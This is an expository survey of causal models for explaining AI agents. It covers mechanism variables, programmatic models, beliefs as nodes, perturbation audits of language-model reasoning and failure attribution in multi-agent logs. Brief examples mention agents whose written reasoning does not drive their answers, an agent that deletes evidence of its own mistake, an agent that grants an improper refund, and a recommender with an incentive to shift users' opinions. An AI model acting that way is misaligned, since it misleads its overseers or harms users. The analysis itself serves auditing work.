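The ordinary arrows run from the mouse's decision to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Giving or denying it the cheese in one episode can't affect the decision it has already made. But the cheese's usual location affects the mouse's decision rule, so an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism variable to the decision's mechanism variable, in the opposite direction to the ordinary arrows.

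Asking whether an agent would have acted differently if its training reward had been different requires the same kind of arrow. In an ordinary graph, setting the reward to 0 doesn't change the action that came before it. With mechanism variables, the analyst changes the function that assigns rewards, trains the agent again and compares the two policies. Déletang and colleagues did something similar with the key and the door, but they varied the training environment instead of the reward. The agent trained only with closed doors nearly always took a key it didn't need, while the agent trained with both open and closed doors did so only about half the time. Two trained networks can differ by chance, so a careful version of this test would train several agents under each condition.

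### Telling decisions from other variables

Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. They also give a three-step method for finding agents.

1. **Find the arrows.** For each pair of variables, including mechanism variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds.
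2. **Test each arrow between mechanisms.** Suppose the rule for D responds to the mechanism of W. Check that it still responds when W no longer affects anything else, and that it stops responding when D no longer affects anything.
3. **Label the variables.** If an arrow passes both tests, D is a decision, and W is something the agent values for its own sake, which Kenton and colleagues call a utility.

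In the mouse's world, the cheese passes both tests. The mouse's position fails the first because it matters only as a means of getting the cheese. If the position no longer affected who got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to care how slippery the ice was.

Mechanism variables can also reveal an ambiguity in an ordinary graph. Other researchers had proposed training a content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks. They concluded from the ordinary graph that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such predictors from past data on users. How people's opinions respond to recommendations then affects the predictor, which affects the policy, so the system adapts to its own influence on people. The ordinary graph looks the same whether or not the predictor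 depends on such data.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method labels every variable correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy. It can fail when the assumptions don't hold. For example, if a human and a robot share a goal, the method treats them as one agent. The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position as its goal.

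*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses changes in an agent's policy to learn about the world it has adapted to. Its algorithm mixes two interventions in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose the ice worked differently, so that a mouse heading left always arrived, but a mouse heading right got stuck in the middle a quarter of the time. If the cheese is on the right with probability q, going right succeeds with probability 0.75q and going left with probability 1 − q. A well-adapted mouse would switch direction when these probabilities were equal, at q ≈ 0.57. An analyst who sees it switch there can calculate the 0.75 without watching the mouse slip.

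### Can anyone intervene on a policy?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that all of this requires a way to measure and set mechanism variables. They measure the mouse's rule by watching many episodes (strictly, infinitely many) after the mouse has finished learning. They intervene on the cheese's mechanism by making a change that lasts for many episodes, so that the mouse can learn about it. Their proof also assumes that someone can make each variable depend on its causes in any way.

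The strongest objection is that nobody can intervene cleanly on a learned rule. An experimenter can't write a new rule into a mouse, so she can only change its surroundings and wait, and the mouse may learn other things in the meantime, such as to be more careful on ice. If she can see the rule only through the mouse's behaviour, the mechanism variable is just her summary of that behaviour, and citing it as the cause doesn't explain anything.

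The objection is weaker for software. An engineer can save a policy, replace it with another, or train it again with a different reward. But retraining doesn't set the policy to a chosen value. The result also depends on the random seed and the order of the training data, so "the policy it would have had" may be a range of policies. Researchers could reasonably report how often retrained agents take the key, but not describe one retrained agent as the one that would have existed.

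Another difficulty is that the mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it, so its earlier positions affect its later rule. Kenton and colleagues merge all those episodes into a single arrow between mechanisms. This is a good simplification if learning takes many episodes, but a person may change her policy after one bad experience.

Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. They say the same about a policy that no longer learns, which is the case for most trained agents. On this view, "it took the key to get the reward" is true of the training process, which would have produced a different policy if keys had been useless, but the finished policy might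 keep collecting useless keys. However, some agents can adapt through their memory even when their network no longer changes, and these may count as agents by themselves.

### Too many policies to list

Suppose an agent has 100 possible states and 4 actions. A policy that picks one action for each state can take 4¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. An experimenter could try only a tiny fraction of them.

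She could instead use a yes-or-no node for each state and action, such as "goes left in state 12". This takes only 400 nodes. But exactly one of the four nodes for each state must be "yes", so she can't set them independently. Of all the ways to fill in the 400 nodes, only about one in 10⁶⁰ is a policy. She could avoid this by using 100 nodes, one per state, with four possible values each.

Neither list shows the structure of the rule. "Go to the key, then to the door" is one short sentence, but the list breaks it into 100 separate facts. The list doesn't show that many of these facts have the same reason, or that they would change together if the agent were looking for something else. This agent also has no memory. If it remembered its last ten observations, with 100 possibilities for each, its policy would have to specify an action for 10²⁰ different histories.

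### Models written like programs

Programmers describe long procedures briefly by reusing pieces of code, and causal models can do the same. Each line of such a model is a structural equation, and a line may run another model, or a new copy of the same one, with some variables set to chosen values. Here is a model called Walk, for an agent in a corridor:

- x = 0 (its position)
- n = 4 (the number of steps left)
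- step = 1
- end = x if n = 0; otherwise, the value of "end" in a new copy of Walk, with x set to x + step and n set to n − 1

Each copy passes the new position to the next, until no steps are left and the agent is at position 4. Setting x and n in a new copy is an ordinary intervention, so the do operator is also how a model gets its inputs.

| Change | Where the agent ends up |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4 |
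| step = 0 in the first copy | 3 |
| step = 0 in the third copy | 3 |
| step = 0 in the definition of Walk | 0 |

Changing one copy makes the agent stand still once, while changing the definition makes it follow a rule of never moving. The model can therefore represent both kinds of change without a node that has 10⁶⁰ values. The analyst supplies a few definitions, and the computer generates as much of the graph as a question requires. The planner that Nashed and colleagues studied also fits this pattern, because it computes a state's value from the values of the states that might come next.

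The graph has no fixed set of nodes, which is a drawback when looking for an actual cause. If an intervention sets n to 2, the third and fourth steps no longer exist, so an analyst can't hold them at their actual values. The model can also fail to give an answer. If n starts at −1, it never reaches 0, and each copy depends on the next one without end. Any value of "end" then satisfies the equations, as long as every copy has the same one. Ibeling and Icard allow models that have infinitely many variables and whose equations may have any number of solutions.

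To answer a counterfactual question, the program also has to save each random number together with the copy that used it.

In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2014) and much of the literature on causality, a "recursive" model is one without cycles, whereas in programming a recursive procedure is one that calls itself.

The biggest limitation is that somebody has to write the definitions. A trained network doesn't come divided into reusable parts with names like "step".

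### Modules for vehicles and robots

For vehicles and robots, engineers already know many of the equations. Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems*, divide a vehicle into modules. A planner chooses a target lane and speed, and times by which to reach them. A controller turns these goals into steering and motor torque, and a physical model works out how the vehicle moves. They add several special kinds of variable to connect the modules:

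- A **previous-time-step variable** finds the value another variable had one step earlier. It turns the model's clock back one step, works out the value and then turns the clock forward again.
- A **buffer** stores values along with their times, so that the program doesn't have to work them out again.
- A **socket** is a place to plug in another module. If nothing is plugged in, the socket draws its value from a probability distribution.
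- A **time-conditional variable** takes its value from one input before a chosen time and from another input after it.

Suppose a car has a speed of 10 metres per second at step 0 and gains 1 metre per second at each step. To find its speed at step 2, the program needs the speed at step 1, which requires the speed at step 0. The buffer contains that value, so the program adds 1 twice and gets 12. The graph has a loop from speed back to speed, but each trip around it goes one step back in time, so no variable causes itself. The same small graph works for a drive of any length, although the stored data grows.

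The buffers make counterfactuals slightly awkward, because a buffer that already contains the speed at step 2 will return that value even if an analyst has since changed the acceleration at step 1. Howard and Kunze suggest joining a second model to the first with a time-conditional variable. The first model supplies the history up to the change, and the second computes what follows.

Other vehicles come and go, so the number of causes of a car's behaviour keeps changing. Howard and Kunze handle this with a chain of modules that collects the influences of all the other vehicles into one set. Each new vehicle adds a link to the chain, with time-conditional variables that let its influence through only while it is present. For example, a van that is present from step 3 to step 7 contributes to the set only during those steps. They prove that the latest version of the model is then also correct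 for every earlier step, as long as each version was accurate when it was built.

This result covers only what happened. The program sets the van's arrival and departure times from observation, and nothing in the model causes them. If the van left because the car refused to let it in, the model can't predict that the van would have stayed had the car given way.

An analyst can intervene on such a model at different levels. If she sets the motor torque to 0 for one step, she changes a single action, and the controller will act to recover the lost speed afterwards. Lowering the target speed instead changes what produces the actions, so the car will stay slow. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* builds on these modules, under the assumption that causes act over only one time step.

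Howard and Kunze design the graph and equations by hand from knowledge of physics, control and planning, because equations are much harder to learn from data. This approach is convincing for the motion of a car but less so for a human driver's plans. The evidence that the added structure improves accuracy is also weak. In *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, Howard (2025) reports that the system built this way performed about as well as his earlier one, although it can express more. If the planner is a trained network, it is still a single opaque module.

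### Compressing a procedure while keeping some interventions

An analyst who has a detailed model may want a shorter one. The usual way to remove a variable is to substitute its equation into the equations of the variables it affects, which statisticians call marginalising. But nobody can then intervene on the removed variable. Willig, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!*, offer a compromise called consolidation. The analyst supplies a model, the variables she cares about, and the interventions she wants to keep. She gets back a function that takes the outside influences and a list of interventions and gives the same results as the full model.

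A row of dominoes is a simple example. In the full model, each domino has its own equation, under which it falls if the one before it falls. Suppose the analyst cares only about the last domino but wants to be able to hold up or push over any one of the others. Under the consolidated rule, the last domino falls if someone pushes the first. If someone intervenes on another domino, the last one instead does whatever that one does. This rule works for a row of any length. If the analyst allowed several interventions at once, the rule would have to specify that only the one nearest the end counts.

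Another example is a cutting tool that loses about 15% of its sharpness each day. The consolidated formula for its sharpness on day t is 0.85^(t − t₀), where t₀ is the last day someone sharpened it. If the tool was sharp on day 0, its sharpness on day 20 is about 0.04 without any sharpening, and 0.27 if someone sharpened it on day 12. Willig and colleagues get this formula by assuming average use every day, so it leaves out the variation that an exact consolidation would have to keep.

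Willig and colleagues also consolidate the policy of an agent in a simple platform game with a coin, a power-up, an enemy and a finishing flag. The agent can defeat the enemy only with the power-up. The full causal graph is too dense to read at normal size. They keep the distances to the objects and the agent's planned order of targets, and they allow interventions that forbid it to target the coin or the enemy. Consolidation reduces the policy to a short rule in which the agent collects the coin unless an intervention forbids it, then goes to the flag. The agent considers one target at a time, so it does not account for the fact that the power-up and the enemy together would be worth more.

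The list of 400 nodes couldn't provide this kind of description. But to find out why the agent avoids the power-up, Willig and colleagues had to go back to the full model, where they found a constant added to the power-up's cost. The analyst also can't use the short rule to work out what would happen if the agent were forced to take the power-up, because that isn't on the list of allowed interventions.

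Keeping more interventions makes the function longer, since each one adds an exception. If an analyst can leave each of 20 yes-or-no variables alone, set it to 0, or set it to 1, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Some exceptions may simplify, as they do for the dominoes, but there is no general way to know in advance. Willig and colleagues think the shortest version is probably impossible to compute for most problems. Their definition also requires an exact match with the full model. This is unrealistic for noisy systems, so they suggest allowing a small error.

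They acknowledge that consolidation replaces a meaningful graph with a "black box" function. The game agent's function is readable because the original equations were simple. Consolidating a large trained network might only produce another large network.

### When the equation is a neural network

A structural equation can be any function, including a neural network. If the network is the agent's own policy, the equation is exact, and running it on a changed input shows what the agent would do. If researchers have instead fitted the network to data about the world, as Yu and colleagues did for StarCraft II, its outputs are estimates, which may be poor when an intervention creates a situation unlike any in the data.

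Whether a node stands for an ordinary equation or a learned network, the graph shows which variables influence the output, but not how. The graphs of two agents may both have an arrow from "door open" to "takes key", although one agent takes keys only when the door is open and the other only when it is shut. An analyst could see this difference by reading an ordinary equation. With a network, she has to run it once with the door open and once with it shut, and if the network has many input variables, she can't try every combination.

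Even the arrows may be uninformative. If the output is a set of probabilities for the agent's actions, changing nearly any pixel in a camera image will change those probabilities slightly. A 100-by-100 image could therefore have 10,000 arrows into the action, most of them unimportant.

A structural equation specifies only which output goes with which input. One network might add two numbers by carrying digits, and another might look up every answer in a memorised table. If they always give the same answers, the same equation describes both. An ordinary structural causal model can't represent this difference unless someone adds nodes for the intermediate steps, which requires finding an algorithm inside the network. In Willig and colleagues' terms, a network written as one equation is a consolidated model that allows no interventions on its internal steps.

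Representing the network as one opaque equation is enough to answer some questions. If a car brakes as a pedestrian steps into the road, an investigator can remove the pedestrian from the recorded input, run the network again and see whether the car still brakes. But this test doesn't show whether the network responded to a person, to movement or to a bright jacket, so an engineer wouldn't know whether the car will brake for someone standing still in dark clothes.

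## Can beliefs, goals and written reasoning steps serve as nodes?

A trained policy written as one equation explains very little about the agent's decisions. People explain each other's actions with beliefs and goals, which are just as complex but much easier to understand. For example, someone might say that a woman went to the café because she was hungry and thought it was open. Language-model agents seem to offer similar nodes, because many write out their reasoning before they act. A belief or a sentence makes an attractive node because anyone can understand its value, but like any causal variable, it needs definite ways to read and set that value.

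### From preferences to a path

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a model of this kind for simulated pedestrians. Their map has 24 places in six categories, such as food and study, with four places in each. Every agent has fixed preferences π over the places, and a list b of 24 yes-or-no beliefs about which ones are open. Each walk follows three equations, in which each ε is a separate source of chance:

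- desire: d = h_d(π, ε_d)
- goal: g = h_g(d, b, ε_g)
- path: τ = h_τ(g, ε_τ)

The first equation samples a category. The second picks a place in that category, excluding any the agent believes is closed, and the third produces a fairly short route there. Suppose an agent wants food and normally chooses among four cafés with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it believes the first is closed, the probabilities for the other three become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Every place on the map is open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

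An observer sees only the paths, so Doering and colleagues trained a neural network to infer an agent's preferences and beliefs from them. It estimates preferences from ten past walks, and beliefs from those walks and five recent ones. For example, an agent that used to visit a café but has lately stopped may think it has closed. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and a summary of the current walk so far, so an analyst can edit one estimated belief and see how the prediction changes.

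The network recovered preferences fairly well. During training, the KL divergence (a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, where 0 is a perfect match) fell from 0.69 to 0.22. The network did worse on beliefs, getting 76% of them right. Always answering "open" would have been right about 86% of the time, because the agents believe only about 13.5% of places to be closed.

A fairer measure is the F1 score for closed places, which combines the share of closures the network finds with the share of its reported closures that are correct. The network scored 33%. Doering and colleagues point out that always guessing "open" would score 0, but always guessing "closed" would score about 24%. When they gave the agents more false beliefs, the score on test walks rose from 39% to 52%. They take this as a sign that the main problem was a shortage of closures to learn from. However,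 the score for always guessing "closed" also rises, from 24% to 46%, so much of the improvement may come from closures being more common.

### What makes a node a belief?

Doering and colleagues used a simulator because nobody can look up what a real pedestrian believes, and any set of walks fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. For example, two people might walk past café A every day on their way to café B, one because she prefers A but thinks it has closed, the other because he prefers B. Their walks look the same, so a network trained only on walks might have a node that tracks "goes to B", which an analyst could call either a belief or a preference. In a simulator, the analyst can compare the node with the agent's true beliefs and preferences.

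An experimenter could tell these two people apart by putting an "open" sign outside café A, because only the first would change her route. This suggests a reasonable standard for saying that a node represents the belief that A is closed. Evidence about A should change the node, and changing the node should redirect the agent in the way its desires would lead us to expect. The pedestrian model can meet only the second condition, because beliefs have no causes in it. An agent that believes A is closed will go on believing it even after walking past the open café.

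The simulator and the network each contain something called a belief. Changing the belief b in the simulator changes where the agent goes, while changing the network's estimate of b changes only a prediction. The change in prediction is informative if it matches how the agent's behaviour shifts when b is changed in the simulator.

Edits to desires work fairly well. Halfway through a walk, replacing the estimated preferences with a preference for one other category moved an average of 0.34 of the predicted probability to that category. But editing beliefs to mark the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 0.015 for familiar agents and 0.024 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because under the simulator's equation an agent never chooses a place it believes to be closed.

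One likely reason is that the network still sees the half-finished walk, which leads towards the old destination. In the structural model the goal causes the path, but the network uses the path to predict the goal. The edited prediction therefore combines the new belief with a path that the old belief produced.

Doering and colleagues also gave the simulated agent the same edited belief or desire and let it choose again. The network's top prediction matched the agent's new destination in 6 to 9% of cases after belief edits and 9 to 22% after desire edits, compared with 4% for a random guess among 24 places. Even a perfect model would sometimes miss, because the agent's choice is partly random. Still, the correctly labelled belief node only weakly reproduces the effect of the agent's belief. Removing the belief node changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than a percentage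 point.

### A graph drawn by a language model

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply both the graph and the equations. Its agent plays games against other language models and tries to predict their moves. In one game, each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80% of the average wins.

The graph starts with an arrow from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's next move. After each round, the language model writes down why the opponent might have moved as it did, and another prompt turns this text into intermediate nodes, such as a belief about what the others will pick. The program merges nodes with the same meaning and keeps the most frequent ones. To make a prediction, it works through the graph from causes to effects. Instead of using a structural equation to compute each node's value, it prompts the language model for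 the value, supplying the values of the node's direct causes and similar examples from earlier rounds.

Cao and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| Arrows straight from observations to the move | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| Intermediate nodes added | 27.1% | 0.51 |
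| Rare nodes removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| Examples from earlier rounds added | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement in prediction came from the plain graph, which contains no beliefs. The intermediate nodes account for most of the extra wins, and Cao and colleagues conclude that these nodes reflect the opponent's underlying decision process. The extra wins may also have a simpler explanation, because a slightly better guess can turn many losses into wins in a game where the closest number wins. The graph does contain reusable information about the opponent. Loading the graph and the stored examples into Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, cut its prediction error from 76% to 46%.

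The nodes may not be the opponent's beliefs, even when they predict its moves correctly. Suppose the last average was 50, so the ideal number was 40, and the opponent now picks 40. It may expect the others to average 50 again, or it may be copying the last ideal number. Both explanations predict the same move in every round. The program stores the reasoning behind any correct prediction, so it would keep whichever explanation the language model wrote.

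An experimenter could separate them by telling the opponent that everyone else is about to pick 10. An opponent that acts on its expectations would drop to about 8, while a copier would stay at 40. Cao and colleagues didn't run this kind of test, and they acknowledge that their arrows are dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes.

### Rewriting one step of the reasoning

With written reasoning, the value of each node is at least there to read. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, models an agent's answer with the question q and the language model's parameters θ as outside influences. The reasoning steps s₁ to sₙ and the answer a are the endogenous variables:

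- sᵢ = fᵢ(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁; θ) + εᵢ
- a = f_a(q, s₁, …, sₙ; θ)

Here εᵢ stands for the randomness in how a language model picks its words. (The plus sign can't be literal, since nobody can add a number to a sentence.) An audit then has four stages:

1. The agent reasons and answers as usual.
2. Another language model rewrites one step so that it contradicts the original, for example by reversing its logic or negating its premise.
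3. The agent continues from the rewritten step, generating all the later steps and the answer again.
4. A language model rates the similarity S of the two answers from 0 to 1.

The sensitivity score is φ = 1 − S. If S and the strength of the rewriting are both above their thresholds, Khanzadeh counts a violation, meaning the answer does not depend on the reasoning as it should. However, he doesn't define strength or give either threshold.

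The published audits used an agent based on GPT-4o and reversed the logic of its first step.

| Type of question | Mean sensitivity | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

It is unclear how many audits these figures cover. Khanzadeh mentions a set of 500 questions but later describes the results as coming from 30 reasoning traces. The rates can't all come from 30 traces, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% requires at least 12, for a total of 35.

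In one audit, the agent had to start from a denial that humans cause global warming, yet its final answer was almost the same as before (a similarity of 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is "Reasoning Theater", and that the answer comes from what the model memorised in training. But he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original answer, so in those cases it did not ignore the rewritten step.

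### What an unchanged answer means

Suppose an agent has to leave a room and has read in a note that the door is locked and the key is in the drawer. It writes "The door is locked", then "So I need the key", and opens the drawer. An analyst asks for a negation of the first sentence. Several things could happen.

| Rewritten step | Next step | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The door is not locked." | "Then I can just leave." | Tries the door |
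| "The door is not locked." | "But according to the note it is, so I need the key." | Opens the drawer |
| "It is not certain that the door is locked." | "I'll take the key to be safe." | Opens the drawer |
| "The door is not locked but jammed." | "I should call for help." | Calls for help |

In the second row, the agent takes the same action as before, but the rewritten step still had an effect, because it sent the agent back to the note. The note served as a backup, like the camera that signals only if the radar misses an obstacle. Halpern's definition handles backups by holding some facts at their actual values, and in the original run the agent did not correct itself. An analyst can approximate holding that fact fixed by making the agent act immediately after the rewritten step. If it then tries the door, "The door is locked" was a cause of its opening the drawer.

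The corrected reasoning in the second row also gives the real reason for opening the drawer. It would be more worrying if the agent wrote "The door is not locked", never corrected it, and fetched the key anyway. Khanzadeh's violation rate counts both cases, and only the new reasoning steps would show which one occurred. He changed the first step to give the change the most room to affect the answer, but this also leaves the most room for corrections. His finding that longer reasoning on general-knowledge questions went with more similar answers is consistent with such corrections.

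The last two rows show that "negate this step" is as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to 200", because one version lowers the agent's confidence and the other adds a new fact. A rewritten step can also be longer or blunter than the original, so if the agent's action changes, the change might have little to do with the step's meaning.

Two controls would help. The analyst can rerun the agent from the same point with the step unchanged, to see how often the action changes by chance, and can reword the step without changing its meaning. If the action changed in 10% of plain reruns, 12% of reworded ones and 40% of negated ones, about 28 percentage points would be due to the new meaning. Khanzadeh reports neither control. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, used the second on language models that search an agent's log for the step where the agent went wrong. Rewording the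 faulty step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error, so that model wasn't relying on the exact phrasing.

### Which step made the run fail?

When a team of language-model agents fails, it can leave a log of up to 130 steps, and developers need to know which of them matter. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) traces causal work on this problem to formal theories of responsibility, including one by Triantafyllou and colleagues.

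*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. For each run, people used the but-for test to mark the step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the agent that took it. If several steps qualified, they marked the earliest.

Another benchmark paper, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3, then at step 8 deletes the only file that would have revealed the mistake. Who&When's definition selects step 3, because correcting it would have saved the run, but the other definition selects step 8, because the agent could still have recovered until then.

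Even when annotators share one definition, long runs are hard to judge. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical mistake in each failed run, ignoring mistakes that the agent later repaired. Their agreement was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers have tried several causal methods on Who&When:

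- Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate a causal graph from features of each step, such as its complexity and timing.
- Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, prompt a language model to follow Pearl's three steps for a counterfactual, imagining the next few turns after a correction. They disclose that an AI system did about 95% of the work on the paper, and they advise readers to be cautious.
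- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, turn the log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps. Their program searches backwards from the failure and excuses any error that a later step corrected.
- FAMAS, another method from 2025, runs the task again many times and looks for steps that tend to go with failure.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the right step.

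| Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 19 | 4 |
| Language model reads the whole log | 13 | 5 |
| Graph estimated from features of the steps | 36 | 18 |
| Three-step counterfactual prompt | 47 | 29 |
| Graph of subtasks, agents and steps | 52 | 29 |
| Repeated reruns (FAMAS) | 24 | 41 |

The methods used different language models, and Ma and colleagues tested on only a tenth of the benchmark, about 18 runs. Finding the responsible agent is easier. Wang and colleagues' program identified the agent about 77% of the time when it had the correct answer to the task, and 69 to 72% when it didn't. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends on how a program presents the log to the language model.

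In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Liao, Zhai and colleagues describe a program that traces how an error spreads from step to step. It separately handles loops, in which agents keep repeating a failed action. The program improved on the previous best results by 4.4 percentage points for shorter runs and 3.45 for longer ones. There are only 58 longer runs, so the 3.45-point gain is two more correct answers.

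FAMAS does best on the longer runs, but it uses about eight times as much text as Wang and colleagues' graph. It is the only method in the table that reruns the task to diagnose a failure. The other causal methods estimate what a correction would have done. The benchmark's labels are also expert judgements of what would have happened, so a high score shows agreement with the experts, who may be wrong.

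### Correcting a step and running it again

Ma and colleagues tested their diagnoses on 50 failed runs. They had a language model repair the step that their method identified as the cause of the failure, then restarted each task from there. The success rate was 38%, compared with 15% without a repair and 18% after a random change. This is better evidence than agreement with annotators, but a random change is a weak control, because an equally sensible repair to some other step might have worked just as well.

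*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of three rewrites of that step turns the failure into a success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%), but 354 of these repairs were based on a language model's prediction of the outcome, not a rerun of the task. The rule is also lenient. If every rewrite had a one-in-five chance of rescuing the run, whichever step it changed, about half of all steps would count as responsible (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49).

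Language models choose their words partly at random, which makes reruns hard to interpret. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) redraws one step at a time from the agent's own policy and lets the run continue. Suppose a customer-service agent writes a greeting, decides to grant an improper refund and then issues it. If the agent would make that decision half the time, redrawing the greeting lowers the failure rate from 100% to 50%, but only because the decision is redrawn too. Redrawing the decision itself also gives 50%, while redrawing the final step leaves the rate at 100%. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step that has a clear effect, which here is the decision.

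That rule can't divide the blame when two steps cause a failure together. For such cases Shah uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players. In one of his tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the published total implies that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. The chance of failure is then 0.09 if the program redraws both steps, 0.3 if it keeps one as it actually was, and 1 if it keeps both. Keeping a step therefore adds 0.21 if the other is redrawn and 0.70 if the other is kept. The average, 0.455, is that step's share of the blame. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps. He has checked the method's accuracy only on artificial models like this one, where the right answer is known.

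### Errors that researchers insert

Deliberately causing failures is one way to get labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. So for every run, an actual intervention shows that the marked step made the difference between success and failure.

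But inserting an error in a text changes more than its correctness, just as negating a step does. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that reads the reasoning one step at a time and can't compare steps. In the two agent systems that record reasoning, it found the inserted error in 95% and 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the agent plays text games, and as a side effect of the insertion it wrote no reasoning afterwards. Picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it 59% of the time.

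Xu and Gao trained language models on these labels, and the models learned to depend on this side effect. They scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

Natural errors, which agents make by themselves, carry no such marks. On another benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes the two kinds, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%, respectively. Both scored 50.3% overall because about two thirds of the errors in the test were inserted. A developer looking for natural errors would be much better off with GPT-4.1.

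## How detailed should a causal explanation of an agent be?

A causal graph of an agent can have one node for its whole memory or a node for every unit in it. The right amount of detail depends on what someone wants to know, and adding a true detail can make a model worse. A hypothetical delivery robot illustrates both points.

The robot works along a straight corridor and returns to its dock when its battery might not last. Each metre of driving uses 1% of the charge. The robot estimates its distance from the dock by counting wheel turns, one per metre, so the estimate is too high if the wheels spin on a wet floor. Its program has three equations:

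- Estimate = Distance + Slip
- Margin = Charge − Estimate
- Dock = 1 if Margin is below 20, otherwise 0

One day the robot has 45% charge and is 10 metres from the dock, but its wheels have slipped for 20 turns. The estimate is 30 metres, the margin is 15, and the robot goes back to charge.

Three analysts explain this with different models. The first has only seen logs of jobs 30 metres from the dock and uses the rule that the robot docks when its charge is below 50%. The second uses charge and true distance, with the rule that the robot docks when Charge − Distance is below 20. The third has the whole program.

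| Question | Charge only | Charge and distance | Whole program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the robot dock? | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| Would it have docked with 90% charge? | No | No | No |
| Would it have docked from 1 metre away, with the same slip? | Yes (wrong) | No | No |
| Would it have docked if the wheels hadn't slipped? | No answer | No answer | No |

The middle model includes a real cause that the simplest one leaves out, yet it gets the event wrong. The simplest model is right by luck, because the slip made the robot behave as if it were on one of the 30-metre jobs. A customer waiting for a parcel may need to know only that the charge was low. A technician given the same explanation might replace a working battery and not dry the floor.

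### What an extra node buys, and what it costs

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, call the conflict between faithfulness and intelligibility a paradox. In their view, an explanation that follows a neural network's real computation is too complicated for most users, and one that users can follow is incomplete or false. They cite a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that gave explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias.

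A short explanation can still be true, because leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. An engineer can truthfully blame a bridge's collapse on one rusted I-beam without describing the rest of the bridge. Similarly, "it came back because its wheels slipped" omits most of the robot's program but correctly implies what would have happened on a dry floor. Trained networks pose a harder problem, because nobody may be able to find a short true explanation. More detail doesn't guarantee understanding either. In the StarCraft II study, the more detailed causal explanations did no better than the standard ones.

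Using fewer nodes can also make interventions ambiguous. Merging the robot's charge and estimate into Margin doesn't affect predictions of whether it docks, because the robot goes back at a margin of 15 whatever its charge and estimate are. But it has that margin both at 80 metres with 95% charge and at 5 metres with 20%, and the trip back takes much longer from 80 metres. A graph that also has to explain how long the trip takes therefore needs a separate node for distance.

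Someone also has to decide whether to draw the arrows by hand or learn them from data. Madumal and colleagues drew their nine-variable graph by hand, so it included only influences they had thought of, just as the analyst with charge and distance hadn't thought of slip. With nine variables, a program that learns the arrows has to choose among about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ possible graphs, even without cycles. Karimi (2026) warns in *Position* that the data required can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that several graphs often fit observational data equally well.

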